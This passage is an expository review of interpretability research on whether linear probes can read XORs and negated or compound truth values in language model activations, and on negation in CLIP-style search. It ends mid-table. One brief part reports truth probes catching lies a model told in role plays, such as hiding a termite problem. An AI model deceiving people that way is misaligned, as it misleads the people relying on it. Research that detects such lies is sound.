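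Readable XORs also give probes new shortcuts. Suppose a prompt contains a film review and a claim that its sentiment is positive or negative. The claim is likely to be correct if the review contains "great" and the claim contains "positive", or if neither word is present. "Both or neither" is the negation of XOR, so a linear probe could use the XORs of a few word pairs to predict whether the claim is correct, even if the model hasn't judged the review. Marks suspected that this was why CCS had seemed to work on models he thought were too small to understand such prompts.

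### Could random layers produce the XOR?

A deep stack of nonlinear layers might make XORs readable by accident. To test this, Marks shuffled the weights within each parameter of LLaMA-2-13B. Shuffling erases what the model has learned but keeps many statistical properties of the weights. Probes could still read has_alice and has_not, because every occurrence of a word still enters the network as the same vector. They could no longer read whether a statement was true, and for "has_alice XOR has_not" their accuracy didn't exceed 75 per cent.

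This result seems to contradict the theorem that a wide random layer makes every pairwise AND readable, since a readable AND makes the XOR readable too. Hänni and colleagues suggest the theorem as a possible explanation for Marks's XORs, but if it were the whole explanation, the shuffled model should have worked as well.

The theorem's conditions may resolve the conflict. The theorem assumes that few features are active, the layer is wide enough, and each feature has either its own input or a suitable encoding. In a shuffled LLaMA, "Alice" and "not" may each contribute only a small part of a neuron's input. Suppose each changes that input by a fraction δ of its usual variation. Averaged over many texts, their separate effects on the neuron's output are proportional to δ, but the product term is proportional to δ², because it depends on how much one feature changes the neuron's response to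 the other. At δ = 0.01, the product term is about a hundredth of the separate effects. The theorem may still guarantee a direction for the product term in a wide enough layer, but a probe with 5,120 weights trained on 2,400 noisy examples could easily fail to find it.

Simulations by Fabien Roger, another participant in the discussion, support this explanation. He passed vectors through ten random ReLU networks with skip connections, which add each network's input to its output. Each entry of a vector was a feature with a value of 1 or −1. Probes couldn't read XORs when the entries were all different features, but they could when the vector consisted of many copies of a shorter vector.

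Copying features increases δ. With 1,000 independent entries, each feature accounts for about 1/√1000, or 0.03, of the variation in a neuron's input. With 100 copies of ten features, each accounts for about 1/√10, or 0.32, so the product term is about 100 times as large. These sizes are only illustrative, but they show how redundancy can substitute for sparsity by reducing the number of different features that contribute to a neuron's input. Roger thought that features in transformers are often redundant, though perhaps not enough for this.

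Marks's dataset may also have put the shuffled model at a disadvantage. A statement and its negation have the same prefix, so their XOR values are opposite. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that has memorised the city and country will tend to misclassify the test statement. Some probes on the shuffled model scored below 50 per cent. Marks gave a similar explanation for this. If statements about India in a balanced dataset happen to be mostly true in the training set, they must be mostly false in the test set. He later repeated the comparison with 10,000 inputs of random text to check for this artefact.

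The shuffled model's result is still good evidence that learned weights matter in LLaMA-2-13B, because probes on the trained model did far better with the same data. It is weaker evidence that random layers can't produce XORs in general.

### What learned weights might contribute

Hoagy Cunningham, who researches sparse autoencoders, suggested that the network may compute A slightly differently when B is present, without ever computing the XOR as such. In a transformer, *attention heads* copy information between positions, and each head divides a fixed total of attention among the words. If a head attends to both "Alice" and "not", each word gets less attention than it would without the other. The contribution from "Alice" then depends on whether "not" is present, which creates a product term.

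Such a difference makes XOR readable only if the effect of "Alice" also changes direction. If "not" only reduces that effect from u_A to 0.9u_A, the four activations still form a quadrilateral with crossing diagonals in one plane, and no line separates the XOR cases. But suppose one head adds the vector p for "Alice", another adds q, and "not" weakens only the first head. "Alice" then adds p + q in affirmative statements and 0.9p + q in negated ones. The product term, −0.1p, generally points out of the plane, so XOR becomes readable with a small margin. Cunningham predicted such small margins, and the late principal components fit his prediction. He proposed a cleaner test with hand-built weights that compute several features in superposition, so that any readable XOR could come only from interference.

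Marks favoured a related explanation, in which the network computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with "A and B", beyond their correlations with A and B separately. A probe could add up these weak signals. Even so, he found near-perfect accuracy surprising, and a rough calculation shows why. If each signal shifts by 0.3 of its standard deviation when A and B are both present, and the signals' noise is independent, a probe that combines 100 signals has an error rate of about 7 per cent. Reducing it to 0.1 per cent takes about 400 signals. For two arbitrary features such as "Alice" and "not", the probe would need many weak correlates or a few very strong ones.

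The XORs could also be useful to the model. Shah pointed out that "not" reverses a claim, so a model might need the XOR of has_not with other features. Marks found this plausible for has_not but not for the XOR of "true" and "banana". The essayist Gwern proposed more broadly that the network might compute many combinations in its early layers, because it isn't yet clear which ones later layers will need, and then discard most of them. He predicted that compressing the network into a sparser or smaller one would remove the XORs.

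Any tendency to make XORs readable would have a limit. Twenty features have 190 XORs of pairs, but about a million XORs of two or more features. These XORs are linearly independent, so if the features can occur in every combination, linear probes need nearly one dimension per XOR to read them all exactly. Thirteen features would need 8,191 dimensions, including those for the features themselves, and LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120. The strongest form of the claim, in which XORs are features that have further XORs with everything else, therefore can't hold exactly in that model for more than 12 freely varying features. Shah expected the signal to become weaker and less useful as more features enter the XOR. Another participant predicted that models would combine only their most salient features.

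Interference and weak correlations fit the evidence best because they explain why the XOR is faint and has no evident use, and why shuffling removes it. Both explanations could be true, and some XORs may still be useful. Marks's probes show only that the XOR is readable. To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to find the heads and neurons that produce the product term and remove them.

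### Replications and newer models

Others who tried similar experiments got weaker results. One participant used an unnamed company's internal model and 100,000 Amazon product reviews, each with "Alice" or "Bob" in front. Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment each exceeded 90 per cent accuracy, but the best probe for their XOR reached only 75 per cent, and the result varied by layer. That 75 per cent is close to what a probe can achieve without a product term. If the sentiment probe is 90 per cent accurate, an "A or B" probe gets about 70 per cent on the XOR, so the result suggests at most a faint XOR signal. The participant described the result as low-confidence.

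Another group tested Pythia-70m, a very small language model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. XOR probes exceeded 75 per cent only at the last layer and at one training checkpoint, step 16,000. These failures count against the claim that language models make the XOR of any two readable features readable, but they don't refute Marks's result, because he used different models and data. His probes succeeded with two conspicuous words in short, very uniform inputs or at the very end of a text, whereas sentiment in a product review is more diffuse.

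No direct replication on a newer model appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, so the main positive result is still based on a single model from 2023. Two papers from 2026 address closely related questions.

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) tested whether a subject and a verb agree in number, which is true when both are plural or neither is. They used three Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. For each word, they collected the scores of 30 linear probes, and then trained a second classifier on the scores of both words. A linear classifier ranked a random agreeing pair above a random disagreeing one with probability 0.73 to 0.76, and a classifier that could multiply scores did so with probability 0.90 to 0.96. However, they took the subject and the verb from different sentences to avoid giving away which words belonged together, so the models never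 processed the two words together and couldn't create a product term for them. The experiment confirms that multiplying scores helps a classifier read an XOR, but it doesn't test whether a model makes XORs readable by itself.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) tested models from the Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 families on a task with four nonsense words. The models had to respond "left" or "right" to each word, and a hidden context determined which response was correct. Switching the context reversed every correct response. Zeng and Wang trained linear decoders to identify the context from activations for one pair of words and tested them on the other pair, which is the kind of shift that Marks's cube represents.

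In sessions where the models had inferred the context switch, ordinary decoding accuracy was 86 per cent, and accuracy on the held-out words was 85 per cent. In the other sessions, the figures were 79 and 75 per cent. Zeng and Wang also used a cosine-based score to measure how parallel the effects of context were across words. The score was about 0.50 in the successful sessions and 0.41 in the others.

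This score gives a rough estimate of the salience of an XOR. If the effects of context for two words have the same length, the cosine between them is (|m|² − |x|²)/(|m|² + |x|²), where m is their average and x is half their difference. A cosine of 0.5 means x is about 0.58 times as long as m. The interaction between context and word is then substantial but less salient than context itself, which fits the small loss on held-out words. The score for word identity across contexts was about 0.96, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.14. Noise in the measured effects lowers the cosine, so both ratios may be too high.

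These features are closely related, though. The correct response depends on both the context and the word, and reversing the context reverses the correct response, so the response is the XOR of the context and a grouping of the words. A model that solves the task has to compute that XOR, whereas combining "Alice" with "not" served no evident purpose in LLaMA-2-13B.

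## Do truth probes still work on statements with "not", "and" and "or"?

A *truth probe* is a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones. Researchers usually feed a model one statement at a time and take the activation at the final full stop, where the model has processed the whole statement. Statements with "not" are the best-studied test of whether such a probe can read a logical combination, because their truth combines two simpler features, whether the statement contains "not" and whether its *plain claim* (the statement without "not") is true.

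| Statement | Contains "not" | Plain claim is true | Statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the XOR of the two before it, so a linear probe that correctly classifies much more than 75 per cent of a balanced set of affirmative and negated statements must be using a product term.

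A truth feature has an evident use, unlike the XOR of "Alice" and "not". Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. In such data, the truth of one statement helps predict the next. The network memorised individual facts within a few training steps. It learned to separate true from false linearly only much later, and its predictions improved when it did.

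### Early failures

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's truth detector using LLaMA-30b, an early open model from Meta, and tested it on negated statements. The probes were small neural networks with ReLU layers, which are more flexible than linear probes. Levinstein and Herrmann trained them on affirmative statements about several topics and tested them on a topic left out of training.

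On scientific facts, the probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. When the researchers negated the statements ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent. About half of the negated statements were true, so the probes did worse than guessing, which would have scored about 50 per cent. On statements about companies, negation lowered accuracy from 72–77 per cent to 43–56 per cent.

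They then added 550 negated company statements to the training data, along with the affirmative originals of the test statements. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent. They concluded that the original probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data, rather than truth itself. But the affirmative datasets contained about 16,000 statements, so negated statements made up only about 3 per cent of the new training data. A probe could get these statements wrong and still fit the training data well.

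Marks and Tegmark identified a likely candidate for the misleading feature, which they called "close association". "Paris" and "France" often occur together, so this feature is present in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". It correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. The log probabilities that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to statements about cities showed the same reversal. Their correlation with truth was 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for the negated versions.

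To fix this, they trained probes on statements together with their negations, so that close association no longer predicted the label. Probes trained on both city statements and their negations were more accurate on other datasets, mainly because they did better on negated Spanish translations ("The Spanish word 'uno' does not mean 'floor'").

For city statements, the direction from mixed data also had more influence on the model's answers. The researchers asked LLaMA-2-13B whether statements about Spanish words were true and added the probe's direction to the activations for false ones. Adding the difference of means from affirmative city statements closed 77 per cent of the gap between the model's answers to false and true statements. Adding the direction from affirmative and negated city statements closed 85 per cent. For number comparisons, however, training on "smaller than" statements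 as well as "larger than" statements made the probe more accurate on Spanish words but reduced the effect of its direction from 71 to 26 per cent.

### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures with a model that has two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P.

Here τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and the polarity p is 1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The vector μ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity, so it includes the effect of the word "not" itself. The *general truth direction* t_G points from false to true for both polarities. Along the *polarity-sensitive direction* t_P, true affirmative statements lie further forward than false ones, but negated statements have the opposite order.

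The product τp is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". It therefore gives the truth of the claim without "not", so t_P serves as the "close association" direction. The general direction t_G is the vector for that truth value multiplied by the polarity, which gives the truth of the whole statement. Without t_G, no linear probe could read truth in both affirmative and negated statements.

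A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't separate t_G from t_P, because p is always 1. The difference between the average true and false activations is 2(t_G + t_P), so the probe points along t_G + t_P. The table gives the probe's readings, relative to μ, when the two vectors are perpendicular and have different lengths.

| Statement | t_P twice as long as t_G | Equal lengths | t_G twice as long as t_P |
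|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | 3 | 0 | −3 |

All three probes classify every affirmative statement correctly. On negated statements, a probe is always wrong if t_P is longer than t_G, doesn't separate true from false if the lengths are equal, and is always right if t_G is longer. Its reading for a true negated statement is |t_G|² − |t_P|², even if the two vectors aren't perpendicular. The calculation is the same as for a probe trained on texts that all lack B.

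Training on both affirmative and negated statements removes the problem only if the two are balanced. If a share q of the training statements is negated, the difference of means is proportional to t_G + (1 − 2q)t_P. The polarity-sensitive part, t_P, disappears when half the statements are negated, but keeps 94 per cent of its weight when only 3 per cent are. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes weren't simple differences of means, but a similar imbalance probably explains why their extra training data helped so little.

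### How well the two directions work

Bürger and colleagues tested their model mainly on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, at layer 12. They used six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and the home countries of inventors, with affirmative and negated versions of each statement. They measured separation by *AUROC*, the probability that a random true statement has a higher reading than a random false one. An AUROC of 1 means every true statement has a higher reading than every false one, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the reverse of 1.

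The direction t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics left out of training, t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the formula predicts. When the researchers averaged the true and false activations for each topic and applied principal component analysis, two components explained more than 60 per cent of the remaining variance and nearly coincided with t_G and t_P. The researchers also found similar pairs of directions in five other models, from the LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma families.

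They then built a classifier that finds t_G and a separate direction for polarity, projects each activation onto both, and fits a logistic regression to the projections. It needs the polarity direction because affirmative and negated statements require slightly different thresholds. On new topics its accuracy was 94 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for ordinary logistic regression and 92 per cent for the difference of means. All three had balanced training data, so for simple statements the balance of the data matters more than the method.

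The choice of method mattered more for lies the model told in role plays, such as one where it played an estate agent hiding a termite problem. The classifier correctly classified about 94 per cent of 104 clear cases, compared with about 79 per cent for logistic regression.

Many of the remaining errors came from a misplaced threshold. True and false statements about cities separated perfectly along t_G, but the threshold had come from other topics, and about 200 of the 1,496 city statements were misclassified, almost all of them false statements. A good AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe with a fixed threshold will work on a new topic.

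### From early to late layers

The lengths of t_G and t_P change from layer to layer, so the same training method can produce a reversed probe in one layer and a working one in another. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They used 1,594 affirmative statements about cities and 1,594 negated ones, training on 70 per cent of each set and testing on the rest.

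Probes trained on affirmative statements were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, they began to work on negated statements too. Tests on affirmative statements alone would not have shown this difference between layers.

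Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance each of the two directions explained:

| Layer | Polarity-sensitive direction t_P | General direction t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 38% | about 10% |
| 12 | about 33% | about 33% |
| 16 | declining | larger than t_P |

If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of the vectors, t_P is about twice as long as t_G at layer 7 and about the same length at layer 12. The layer 7 ratio matches the worked example in which the probe gets every negated statement wrong. At layer 12, a probe trained on affirmative statements should be close to guessing on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12, and the direction they trained on affirmative statements did fail to separate true negated statements from false ones.

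Marks and Tegmark had already seen signs of this change in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the directions that separate true from false in affirmative and in negated city statements were opposite. In later layers they were perpendicular, and later still they aligned. These two directions are t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is −0.6 when t_P is twice as long as t_G, 0 when the lengths are equal, and 0.6 when t_G is twice as long as t_P. A gradual increase in the length of t_G relative to t_P is therefore enough to produce all three stages.

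Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. The formula can still describe the other layers if the lengths vary, so their results limit how widely Bürger and colleagues' measurements apply but don't contradict the geometry.

Levinstein and Herrmann's reported failures don't fit this account as easily. They probed the last layer of LLaMA-30b and two other layers within eight of it, where t_G should have dominated. They took the activation at the last word instead of the full stop, but this made little difference in their initial tests. However, LLaMA-30b was weaker than its successors and may never have represented truth consistently across affirmative and negated statements.

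### More capable models do better

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that whether a probe transfers to negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions in eight Llama models, using the same six topics as Bürger and colleagues. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

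| Model | Successful topics out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct version | 6 |

The probes therefore worked better on models that were more capable in general. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, logistic regression, difference of means, linear support vector machines and small neural networks all performed about equally well. This suggests that the failures in weaker models come from how those models represent truth, not from the probes' linearity.

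The test is lenient because it counts an AUROC of 0.51 as a success, although a probe with that score is nearly useless for classification. For a difference-of-means probe in the two-direction model, the AUROC exceeds 0.5 if t_G is even slightly longer than t_P. The counts therefore show whether the general direction dominates, but not how reliably the probe separates true statements from false ones.

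The choice of layer could also affect the ranking. Bao and colleagues used one layer per model, the one where true and false statements differed most relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 12 in the base version and layer 13 in the instruct version. Poulis and colleagues report that t_G and t_P explain about the same amount of variance at layer 12 of the instruct version, so both choices are close to that balance point. The 8B model might have succeeded on more topics a few layers later. Comparing all layers would show how much of the difference between models comes from capability and how much from the depth at which each model combines "not" with the plain claim.

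Bao and colleagues also checked that the probes weren't creating the truth direction themselves. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained probes on its activations for statements about animals. These probes had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for probes on the trained model.

### Why "and" and "or" are easier

Statements with "and" and "or" require less of a model than statements with "not", because a probe can classify them without a product term. If a statement combines two claims, we can add 1 for each true claim and another 1 if the connecting word is "or". The statement is true exactly when the total is at least 2.

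| True claims | Total with "and" | Truth with "and" | Total with "or" | Truth with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | False | 1 | False |
| 1 | 1 | False | 2 | True |
| 2 | 2 | True | 3 | True |

A single direction and threshold can therefore separate true from false statements for both "and" and "or", even if the model has only recorded the truth of each claim and which word connects them. A truth probe's success on such statements doesn't prove that the model has combined the claims into one judgement.

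Probes trained on simple statements do transfer to compound ones. Bao and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on all the affirmative and negated statements and tested them on pairs of affirmative claims joined by "and" or "or". Every type of probe had an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, on every topic. On three of the six topics, the probes did considerably better with "and" than with "or".

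Because of how the test statements were built, a probe can score well above an AUROC of 0.5 by reading only one of the two claims. In the "and" statements, which follow the design of Marks and Tegmark, each claim is true with probability 1/√2, or about 71 per cent, so that half of the compounds are true. A probe that read only the second claim would have an AUROC of 0.79. In most of the "or" statements, the two claims cannot both be true, as in one that places the city of Korla in either Azerbaijan or Russia. A probe that read only the second claim would have an AUROC of 0.75 on these. Results would have to be well above these values to show that a probe takes both claims into account.

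At most one claim in such a pair is true, so the truth value of the "or" statement equals the number of true claims, 0 or 1. A linear readout can return this value exactly, which it can't do for an ordinary "or". Most of these statements therefore don't test the case where both claims are true.

Bürger and colleagues examined whether compound statements with "and" and "or" require further truth directions. A direction trained on affirmative city statements transferred to affirmative scientific facts but not to negated statements. A direction trained on both affirmative and negated city statements worked on negated statements and also separated true from false compounds better. Adding compounds to the training data improved the results on compounds only slightly. Using principal component analysis, they found no significant third component.

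They found a trace of additional structure after removing t_G and t_P from the training activations. A direction trained on what remained could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. When they added "and" statements to the training data, the direction again generalized to "and" and "or" statements on other topics. So the activations contain some truth-related information specific to compound statements, but it barely improves a probe that already has t_G.

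None of these compounds contained "not". A probe that works on "not" and on "and" separately may still fail on a statement such as "Paris is in France and Rome is not in Italy", because the model has to work out the truth of the negated claim before the probe can add it to the truth of the other claim.

### Counting and arithmetic

Truth probes are much less reliable on statements that require counting. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on five-city statements had an AUROC of about 0.82 on new ones. A probe trained on two-city statements was nearly perfect on two-city statements, but its AUROC on five-city statements was 0.57, barely better than guessing.

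Performance dropped when the list grew from two cities to three, and changed little with four or five. The two-city task resembles "and", because "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" is true when both cities are in France. With three cities, the statement is true if two are in France but false if all three are. As with "exactly one of A, B and C", no linear probe can separate these cases by adding up the truth of the separate claims, so the model itself has to compare the count with the stated number.

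Separability theory therefore predicts the boundary that the experiment found. Poulis and colleagues attribute it more generally to the model's need to compute and store intermediate results. Both explanations could be right, since the model can supply the missing product terms only if it manages that computation. Longer lists also make the statements longer, and the researchers probed only the final token, so the model may have stored the answer elsewhere or in a nonlinear form.

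Arithmetic gave similar results. At layer 25, a probe could separate correct equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", from incorrect ones. The two groups overlapped more as the number of operations rose to two and then three. A probe trained on equations with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on equations with three. Truth also became readable in the middle to late layers, later than it did for city statements.

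The probe trained on one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, including negated statements and those with "and", although its training data didn't include cities or the word "not". This is good evidence that the model has a direction for correctness that doesn't depend on subject matter.

But this direction depends on the prompt. When the researchers wrote "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for statements about cities became almost perpendicular to those for statements on their own. Different instructions of this kind produced similar directions. Without "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the original, so the question alone didn't cause the change. In some layers, probes trained on statements without instructions performed much worse on statements with them. A truth probe that handles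 "not" in one format may therefore fail on the same statements in another.

### How a model computes "not"

Adding a fixed vector for "not" can't reverse the order of a truth probe's readings, because it shifts them all by the same amount. Suppose a true claim has a reading of 1 and a false one has a reading of −1. Adding a "not" vector that shifts both by 0.5 gives 1.5 and −0.5, so the negation of the true claim has the higher reading, although it is false. A *linear map*, which multiplies the activation by a matrix, can reverse the order by changing the sign along the probe's direction.

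An early study, *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017), found a linear map of this kind in a recurrent neural network, an older type of language network, that had learned to communicate about sets of objects in a reference game. The map, applied to the network's internal messages, corresponded closely to negation. The fit was looser for "and" and "or". For "or", the transformed message gave the expected result for 92 per cent of individual objects but for only 19 per cent of complete sets. The two figures are compatible because, if errors on different objects were independent, a set of 20 objects would be entirely correct 19 per cent of the time.

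A linear map for "not" doesn't make the whole computation linear, because the network must apply the map when "not" is present and leave the activation unchanged when it isn't. In a transformer, whether the map is applied depends on information from different words that attention must combine.

*How Language Models Process Negation* traced how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B handle "not", using 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt without "not". In the early layers, attention heads copy information about "not" to the position of the negated phrase. By layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, a linear classifier could detect this information there almost perfectly. In the middle layers, around layer 14, attention heads carry the meaning of the negated phrase to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Later layers raise the scores of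 suitable answers.

The timing fits the results for truth probes in the instruct version of the same model. In layers 4 to 10, the activations already contain information about "not" and the plain claim, but a probe trained on affirmative statements still reads only the plain claim. The general truth direction catches up at about layer 12 and is stronger by layer 16, close to the layers where attention carries the combined meaning forward. One task involves completing a phrase and the other judging a finished statement, so the match suggests but doesn't prove that the same heads are responsible.

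The model could arrive at the negated meaning in two ways. It could construct a new concept, so that "not gas" becomes something like "solid", or it could suppress words related to "gas" and leave the alternatives. The researchers converted the output of the attention layers directly into scores for words, and had another language model check the ten highest and ten lowest. For more than 80 per cent of the examples, the top ten words in at least one layer included one related to the negated meaning. For more than 30 per cent, the bottom ten included one related to the original concept. They concluded that the models use both methods but rely more on construction.

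The gap between 80 and 30 per cent may exaggerate the difference, because many more words fit "not in Asia" than fit "in Asia". The checker also had 90 words per example to choose from, ten in each of nine layers. However, a more specific result supports construction. The researchers inspected about 20 examples by hand, and in 8 they found components of the later layers that directly favoured words for the negated concept, such as "Windows" after a prompt about operating systems that are not open source.

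Models often give the wrong answer to negated prompts even though they process "not" internally. The researchers tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. The models preferred the correct one of two answers 92 to 97 per cent of the time on prompts without "not", but only 45 to 58 per cent of the time on negated prompts. Errors included "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Adding the negation still shifted the scores towards the correct answer in 95 to 98 per cent of cases, though often by too little to change the model's answer.

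Attention heads in the middle to late layers account for part of this failure. They favour words that often occur with the negated phrase, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". When the researchers stopped these heads from bringing in information from other words, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2 to 65.9 per cent in Mistral-7B. In OLMo-2, which has public checkpoints from its training, this accuracy fell sharply early in training and then partly recovered, so the bias seems to form during pre-training.

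A truth probe in the middle layers could therefore be right about a negated statement even when the model answers incorrectly. A model's mistakes with "not" don't show that its activations lack the correct combination, because later layers may override it.

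## Can a single embedding vector express "A but not B" in search?

Many search systems use a trained *encoder* to turn each query and each document or image into a vector, called an *embedding*. The system scores each item by the inner product of its embedding with the query embedding, and returns the items with the highest scores. The query embedding therefore acts as a linear probe, and the cut-off of the results list is its threshold. Unlike an ordinary probe, it isn't trained on labelled examples of what the searcher wants, so the encoder has to find a suitable direction from the query's words alone. For "A but not B", a trained probe would add the vector for A and subtract the vector for B.

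### Removing B from the query

Widdows (2003), in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, constructed a query vector with a formula. If a and b are the vectors for two words and b has length 1, then

a NOT b = a − (a·b)b.

This subtracts the part of a that lies along b, so the result is perpendicular to b. Suppose someone who wants to read about spiders searches for "web NOT internet". Let the vector for "internet" be b = (1, 0) and the vector for "spiders" be (0, 1). The vector for "web" is a = (0.8, 0.6), because the word refers to the internet more often than to spiders. Then a·b is 0.8, and the new query is (0.8, 0.6) − 0.8(1, 0) = (0, 0.6).

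| Document about | "web" (0.8, 0.6) | "web NOT internet" (0, 0.6) | Trained direction (−0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spiders only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The internet only | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Both | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Orthogonal negation ranks documents about spiders above documents about the internet. But a document about both gets the same score as one about spiders only, because the query vector is orthogonal to the internet direction. A probe trained on "spiders and not the internet" gives the document about both a lower score. If the system scales all document vectors to length 1, the orthogonal query's score for that document falls to 0.42, but so does its score for a document about spiders and cookery.

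The method therefore suits ambiguous words, where few documents use both meanings. Most search engines of the time handled NOT by deleting results that contained the unwanted word. In retrieval experiments, Widdows found that vector negation removed unwanted terms and also reduced the occurrence of related words, which a filter for one word misses. *Towards logical negation in compositional distributional semantics* later tested a version of the same projection in a small demonstration on sentence entailment.

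### Captions that say "no"

In Widdows's method, the searcher specifies which word to negate. Current systems usually receive a phrase such as "a beach with no people" and rely on the encoder to interpret the negation. The best-studied case is CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and one for text. CLIP is trained to give an image and its caption embeddings with high cosine similarity, so the caption's embedding can serve as a probe on image embeddings.

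*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested such models with NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images. One task added a statement about an absent object to ordinary captions and required the model to find the matching image. For photographs from the COCO dataset, the right image was among CLIP's top five results for 54.8 per cent of the original captions and 48.0 per cent of the negated ones. A model that ignored the added statement would have scored the same on both, so the drop suggests that naming an absent object moves the query closer to images that contain it.

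In the second task, the model chooses among four captions, so guessing scores 25 per cent. CLIP scored 39 per cent on COCO, the highest of the CLIP models tested, and larger versions did no better. On another set of photographs, CLIP was right 82 per cent of the time when the correct caption was affirmative, but only 3 per cent when it was negated.

A score of 3 per cent is far worse than guessing. For a photograph that shows a dog but no cat, "This image does not include a cat" is correct and "This image does not include a dog" is wrong. If the encoder ignores "not", the wrong caption matches the photograph better because it mentions the dog. Truth probes trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones in the same way.

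Alhamoud and colleagues also trained CLIP further on different kinds of captions. All figures are percentages for COCO.

| Further training | Right image in top five, ordinary captions | Right image in top five, negated captions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Ordinary captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Captions that mention absent objects | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
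| The same, plus multiple-choice examples | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Captions with negation raised retrieval on negated queries by 9.8 points, but ordinary captions alone raised it by 6.5, so most of this gain may have little to do with negation. The multiple-choice gain is better evidence that the negation itself helped, because ordinary captions lowered that score.

*NegVQA* (2025) reports that 20 models that generate answers to questions about images also have significant trouble with negation. It finds that performance first falls and then rises as models get larger.

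### Does CLIP's geometry rule out negation?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that more training can't solve the problem because no CLIP-like space has the right geometry. They claim that such a space can't correctly represent any two of the following at once: basic image content, negation, spatial relations and *attribute binding* (which property belongs to which object). Their proofs pair basic content with each of the other three.

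The argument about binding assumes that the embedding of an image with two objects is the sum of the objects' embeddings, up to scaling, and that an attribute such as "red" adds the same small vector to any object. A red car and a black ball then give (car + red) + (ball + black), which is also the sum for a black car and a red ball. The two images have the same embedding because attributes are added to objects, not multiplied with them as in a tensor-product representation.

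Kang and colleagues derive the first assumption by finding the vector that best matches the two objects and least matches all others. But their stated requirement is weaker, since the image only has to match its own objects better than other objects. An embedding with a small extra component for "red car" would still meet this requirement and distinguish the two images.

The argument about negation has the same gap. Kang and colleagues derive that the best vector for "not chair" is the exact opposite of the vector for "chair", and likewise for "penguin". Reversing both vectors leaves their inner product unchanged, so "not chair" and "not penguin" are as dissimilar as "chair" and "penguin". This violates the requirement that the negated captions be more similar to each other, since many images fit both. But vectors that aren't exact opposites can meet all the paper's requirements for negation.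 In this example, the third coordinate is a direction that the negated captions share with all images:

| Caption | Vector | Score for a chair image (0.8, 0, 0.6) | Score for a penguin image (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
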